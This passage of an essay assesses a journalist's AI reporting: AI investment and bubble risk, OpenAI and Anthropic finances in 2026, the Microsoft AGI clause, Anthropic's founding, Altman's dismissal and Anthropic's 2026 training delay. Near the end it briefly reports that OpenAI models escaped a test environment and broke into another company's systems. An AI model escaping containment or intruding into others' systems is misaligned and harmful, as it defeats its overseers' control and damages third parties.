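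The other difference is demand. Telecoms companies in the late 1990s laid far more cable than anybody needed, whereas the FT's December column reported that AI companies could not build data centres fast enough to meet demand. But it warned readers to "watch out below" when supply caught up. *The AI boom is not a bubble* (2025), an FT article published a few days later, accepted that valuations were spectacular and that a bust could come, but found no mania or irrationality.

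Hoffman herself gave the main evidence on the other side. Morgan Stanley analysts had found that capital spending at companies such as Google and Oracle was already higher, relative to sales, than at the American shale companies of the 2010s, and was nearing the levels of the dotcom telecoms boom. Counting data-centre leases, which the official spending figures leave out, made the comparison look worse. Private valuations were also a worry. IEEE ComSoc's *FT*, a summary of an FT report, said that ten loss-making AI start-ups had gained close to $1 trillion in value in a year.

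Some investors think a bubble wouldn't be a bad thing. LIMS's *AI's double bubble trouble* quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, saying "Bubbles are great", because they move large amounts of money into new technology and infrastructure. The article distinguishes a "good" industrial bubble from a "bad" speculative one and argues that we probably have both. Even if Schmidt is right that bubbles benefit society, Oracle's lenders could still lose money.

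Hoffman's argument works well for Microsoft but badly for OpenAI, which has no older business to fund it. Strong and weak companies are also harder to separate than his argument suggests, because the strong ones expect a lot of future income from the weak ones. OpenAI has agreed to buy an extra $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. According to DIGITIMES's *Anthropic strikes massive cloud pact with Google, highlighting AI industry concentration*, Anthropic reportedly promised Google about $200 billion over five years, more than 40 per cent of the contracted future revenue that Google's parent had disclosed. If investors stopped funding the model makers, much of this spending could disappear.

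### The companies' finances in 2026

The big companies' spending rose faster than forecast. The December column had cited a Morgan Stanley projection of $620 billion for 2026. By May, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet alone planned to spend about $700 billion on data centres, up from nearly $400 billion in 2025, according to the technology analyst Evans (2026).

So far the AI companies have been able to pay. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 43 per cent in the quarter to June, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, told customers to expect capacity shortages to continue. Tunguz records that Microsoft's operations produced $55.4 billion of cash in that quarter and that it spent $35.8 billion on capital projects, leaving $19.6 billion. Nearly 90 per cent of its cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than the makers of frontier models, which suggests that demand does not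 come only from AI companies spending investors' money. But Microsoft expected capital spending of more than $50 billion in the following quarter, which would leave less cash to spare.

OpenAI's results are much harder to interpret. It spent more than $34 billion in 2025 and its net loss rose eightfold, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). Revenue then rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra. Businesses now provide more than half of its revenue, so the surge in business spending that the FT could not foresee in December had begun within months. But the computing needed to serve these customers cost OpenAI $8.4 billion in 2025 and is projected to cost $14.1 billion in 2026.

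OpenAI does not expect to support itself soon either. AI Central gave an earlier projection that it would lose a total of $115 billion through 2029. In September 2026 the FT reported that OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. The periods differ slightly, but the expected shortfall has clearly grown along with revenue.

Anthropic's growth has been more remarkable. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reported that its annualised revenue was $14 billion in February 2026, and that Anthropic attributed the growth to its focus on business customers, who will pay more than consumers. In May Anthropic (2026) announced that the figure had passed $47 billion and that investors valued the company at $965 billion. When it began selling shares to the public in November, it had more revenue and smaller losses than OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal article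 summarised by The Currency.

Anthropic, a smaller start-up, overtook OpenAI in two years, which supports Waters' claim in a 2024 column that OpenAI lacked a moat. But Anthropic could face the same problem. Stratechery judged from Anthropic's share prospectus that the core business was very profitable and that competition might eliminate all the profits. In another newsletter, Evans (2026) wrote that running models for customers clearly earns more than it costs, but that prices and margins are far from settled. Uber had already used up its AI budget for 2026, and other companies have begun mixing cheaper models with the expensive ones.

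Stock market investors have not treated all this spending alike. When the big companies raised their spending plans again in the spring, Alphabet's and Amazon's shares rose and Microsoft's were flat, but Meta's fell by 10 per cent. Evans pointed out that Meta has no cloud business, so it can't earn its money back by renting computers to other companies. Private investors were bolder, valuing Anthropic at $965 billion. Evans noted that this was more than the combined value at flotation of every venture-backed company that listed in the United States from 1995 to 2000.

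Microsoft and Google can keep building when their shares fall because they pay for most of it out of profits, but OpenAI is losing money and can't do the same. It raised $122 billion earlier in 2026 (The Verge, 2026), but even if it had all of that money left, it would need another $156 billion to cover the cash it expects to lose by 2030. In June it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and buyers will help cover those losses.

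## How did he treat the conflict between safety and commercial pressure?

Waters mostly treated safety as part of a story about who controlled and funded the AI companies. None of the pieces confirmed as his is a signed column on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. But he twice reported on people who feared such a catastrophe, first when some of them left OpenAI to found Anthropic and again when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. Both stories go back to OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft.

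### Microsoft's first billion

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with the stated goal of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted in Kahn's 2019 Fortune article on the Microsoft deal). But its research was expensive. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) puts its early cloud computing costs at close to $8 million, about a quarter of its expenses. Its first GPT language model had 117 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The second had 1.5 billion and the third would have 175 billion, and few donors give enough to fund such growth.

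In 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Announcing the deal, OpenAI (2019) said the obvious way to pay for computing was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", mainly through Microsoft. In Microsoft's announcement (2019), Nadella promised to keep "AI safety front and center". A little over three years later, OpenAI released a product of its own, ChatGPT.

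*Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*, in The Irish Times, reprints the FT's report on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The reprint has no byline, but Waters ran the FT's San Francisco bureau at the time and may have written it. According to the report, OpenAI's board would keep control of all decisions about research and its use, and Microsoft could appoint only one director. OpenAI would spend much of the money on computing from Microsoft, an early case of the supplier finance that Waters examined in OpenAI's deal with Nvidia six years later.

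Waters also looked at the science. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, wanted to test whether a neural network about the size of the human brain could become an AGI. He thought this would take a computer 100,000 times more powerful than those of 2019. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought any group with a single view of how thinking works would fail.

### The AGI clause

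The partnership also had an unusual term under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Microsoft could make money from ordinary products, while a board with a duty to humanity would control anything more powerful.

The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft required somebody to decide when AGI had arrived. Willison (2026) followed its wording over seven years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is far too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. An unpublished agreement from 2023, which The Information reported the following year, defined its arrival much more exactly, as the point when OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits due to its earliest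 investors, about $100 billion.

That definition made the clause nearly useless as a safety measure, because it depended on whether investors could expect their full return. A system might be dangerous long before it could earn $100 billion, and Microsoft would still have kept its rights to it.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI. They changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. The new terms suited both companies, since OpenAI could sell through other cloud providers and Microsoft no longer risked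 losing its rights because of a scientific judgement.

### The founding of Anthropic

In *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (28 May 2021), Waters and Kruppa reported that former OpenAI researchers had raised a record $124 million for a new company, Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had led AI safety work at OpenAI, ran the company. The researchers had left after disagreements over OpenAI's direction following Microsoft's investment, when research and commercial interests came into tension.

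Anthropic also planned to build large AI models. It wanted them to be more interpretable, so that people could understand how they reached their answers, and it wanted to use human feedback in developing them. Its stated mission was to develop AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity. This was a news report about a fundraising, and it discussed safety to explain why a company had split and what the new one was for. It gave no sign of whether Waters thought Amodei's fears were justified.

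Amodei later described the break differently. *Anthropic*, by Guo, Ao and colleagues, quotes him as saying that after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, he and his colleagues believed models would keep improving, almost without end, as they received more computing power. They also believed that scaling alone would not give a model the right values, so it needed separate work on alignment, or safety. "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together," he said. He did not mention Microsoft in that passage, though Guo and colleagues write that other founders, including Jack Clark and Chris Olah, worried about "industrial capture".

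More recent accounts add personal quarrels. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* begins its timeline of the break with differences between Amodei and Brockman in 2016, three years before Microsoft invested, followed by a loss of trust in OpenAI's leaders and a struggle over who would control the language models and get credit for them. A Wall Street Journal history carried by To Vima describes a debate between Amodei and Brockman at a shared house in early 2016 over the right way to build AI.

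Still, the safety dispute involved specific demands. An account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* describes Amodei giving Altman a ranked list of them. One was to preserve the "merge-and-assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to building AGI and help it instead. That promise would be hard to reconcile with investors' expectation of a return.

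Waters and Kruppa explained well why the quarrel came to a head, but their account makes the investment look more decisive than it probably was. "Research against commerce" is also too simple a description. Amodei believed that better models needed more computing power, so his new company would also need enormous amounts of money. He and his colleagues wanted to make the decisions themselves. Their own account deserves some caution too, because the founders of a company that sells itself on safety have a reason to remember its founding as a matter of principle.

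### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who followed him, and 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Four days after dismissing him, the board took him back. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, three of the four directors who had removed him, lost their seats.

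Waters' fullest confirmed writing on AI safety is *OpenAI and the rift at the heart of Silicon Valley* (2023), a long analysis of the crisis at OpenAI that he wrote with his FT colleague John Thornhill. In the text reposted by Today in the Markets, they asked whether OpenAI's structure was simply badly designed or whether the company's troubles pointed to a deeper conflict across the industry.

Waters and Thornhill wrote that "the demands of capital" had brought two sets of beliefs into conflict inside OpenAI. One was Silicon Valley's usual confidence that enough ambition and venture capital can overturn any business. The other was long-termism, the view that decisions today must take account of people who will live far in the future, which makes preventing human extinction extremely important. Toner had recently co-written a paper that implicitly criticised the company for releasing ChatGPT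 without detailed safety testing, which had led rivals to hurry or bypass their own reviews.

Waters and Thornhill wrote that if the directors had expected to have the final say over OpenAI's technology, "they seem to have been mistaken". They described Microsoft's pressure as just the kind of outside influence that OpenAI's structure was supposed to resist. Toby Ord, one of the philosophers behind long-termism, told them that much of the power seemed to lie with Altman personally, along with the employees and Microsoft.

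They let others argue about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it "preposterous" to think AI could threaten humanity. Ord thought it "ridiculous" to claim there was no existential risk. Critics said that giving future people equal weight could become an excuse for oppressing people alive now, and Stuart Russell answered that most long-termists give less weight to distant generations. Russell, Ord and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has supported AI safety work, got more space than the sceptics. That might reflect the writers' sympathies, but people who worry about AI were also the obvious ones to ask about a board with such people on it.

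They treated regulation similarly. They described that month's summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries discussed the dangers of advanced AI, and British and American plans for permanent safety institutes. Tallinn wanted much stronger regulation. Waters and Thornhill noted that leading scientists disagreed so widely about AI's abilities and future that regulators would find it hard to know what to do. This is a sensible practical point, but it isn't a position for or against any particular law.

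In a signed column also carried by Today in the Markets, Thornhill wrote that it would be "a tragic mistake" to stop trying to hold the leaders of AI companies to account, since AI posed "potentially catastrophic risks". He and Waters shared a byline that month, but that is not a reason to attribute this opinion to Waters.

Two of OpenAI's new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, later disputed that safety had caused the crisis. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, they cited a law firm's review that rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr. Altman's replacement". They had an obvious interest in saying so. But Waters and Thornhill had written that the board had not explained the immediate cause. Their account of why OpenAI was unstable could be right even if the old board removed Altman mainly because it didn't trust him.

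### Was it enough to follow the money?

The best argument for Waters' approach is that it explains why the board lost, which a reader who knew only the charter would not have expected. The board's legal powers were clear, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers, and its staff could find work elsewhere. Stuttaford (2023), in *AI*, cites a New York Times report that Microsoft had also negotiated rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and copies of its key source code and model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Microsoft could probably have carried on without the board, which would have struggled without Microsoft's support.

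Whatever one thinks of the danger, it is useful to know who had power over the company. Stuttaford and Tallinn both needed to know this, though they disagreed about what should happen next. Stuttaford regarded the fear of extinction as close to superstition and thought AI companies should answer to shareholders, the law and regulators like anyone else. Tallinn wanted companies to have "thoughtful governance structures" but admitted that the crisis had shown such structures to be weaker than he had hoped. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its boards in September 2026. He will sit on the safety and security committee, and his influence will also depend partly on how far OpenAI can refuse its investors and suppliers.

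But knowing who controlled OpenAI isn't enough to judge whether the directors were right to act. Risking the company's collapse could have been reasonable if it was the way to stop OpenAI from building something that was close to completion and might kill a great many people, but if the danger was imaginary, they nearly destroyed a successful business for nothing. Waters and Thornhill gave readers LeCun's opinion and Ord's, but little technical evidence for choosing between them. Toner told an FT podcast that the field was more like alchemy than rocket science, so perhaps nobody could have settled the matter in 2023. A reporter could still have asked what tests OpenAI ran before releasing a model, what the tests could detect and what result would have stopped the release.

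Waters could do that sort of reporting. His story about the amateur who beat a Go program described a concrete technical weakness and explained why it might matter for other systems. The objection has also grown stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, and knowing who owned OpenAI's shares would not have helped people much in understanding that failure.

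### Can Anthropic resist the pressure?

Anthropic is now a good test of whether a safety-minded company can resist commercial pressure. Its researchers left OpenAI after it took Microsoft's money, but Anthropic needs outside money as badly as OpenAI did and has come to depend on several suppliers. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion, more than 500 times the sum Waters and Kruppa had reported five years earlier. The Financial Times' *Anthropic finalises $65bn funding deal to surpass OpenAI's valuation* reports that Amazon and three makers of memory chips invested in the round, and that Anthropic would spend the money on computing power.

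Anthropic's legal structure offers some protection. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and an independent trust appoints some of them. But the law doesn't require the directors to put the mission first, and OpenAI's board had stronger powers on paper in 2023.

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence. In the spring it limited its Mythos model to trusted partners because of the model's skill at cyber security, though it was already preparing a wider release on the day it announced the $65 billion. It was also fighting the US Defense Department over military uses of its technology, but the FT found that the dispute had "scarcely dented" its financial progress, and growing that fast makes it easier for a company to keep some principles.

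On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei went further. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

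The company had begun selling shares to the public that month, so this was an awkward time to tell investors that the next product would be late. The delay is evidence that Anthropic can resist some commercial pressure. But it also costs the company fairly little, because customers can keep paying for the existing models and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic had also been short of computing capacity earlier in the year, so it might use some of the idle training chips to serve customers. The pause on releases could cost more, because it has no fixed end and competitors can use the time to catch up.

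The effect on safety may also be small, since six weeks is a short time to improve the security and alignment of a frontier model. A much longer delay would do more but would be much harder to defend to shareholders if OpenAI or Google kept going.
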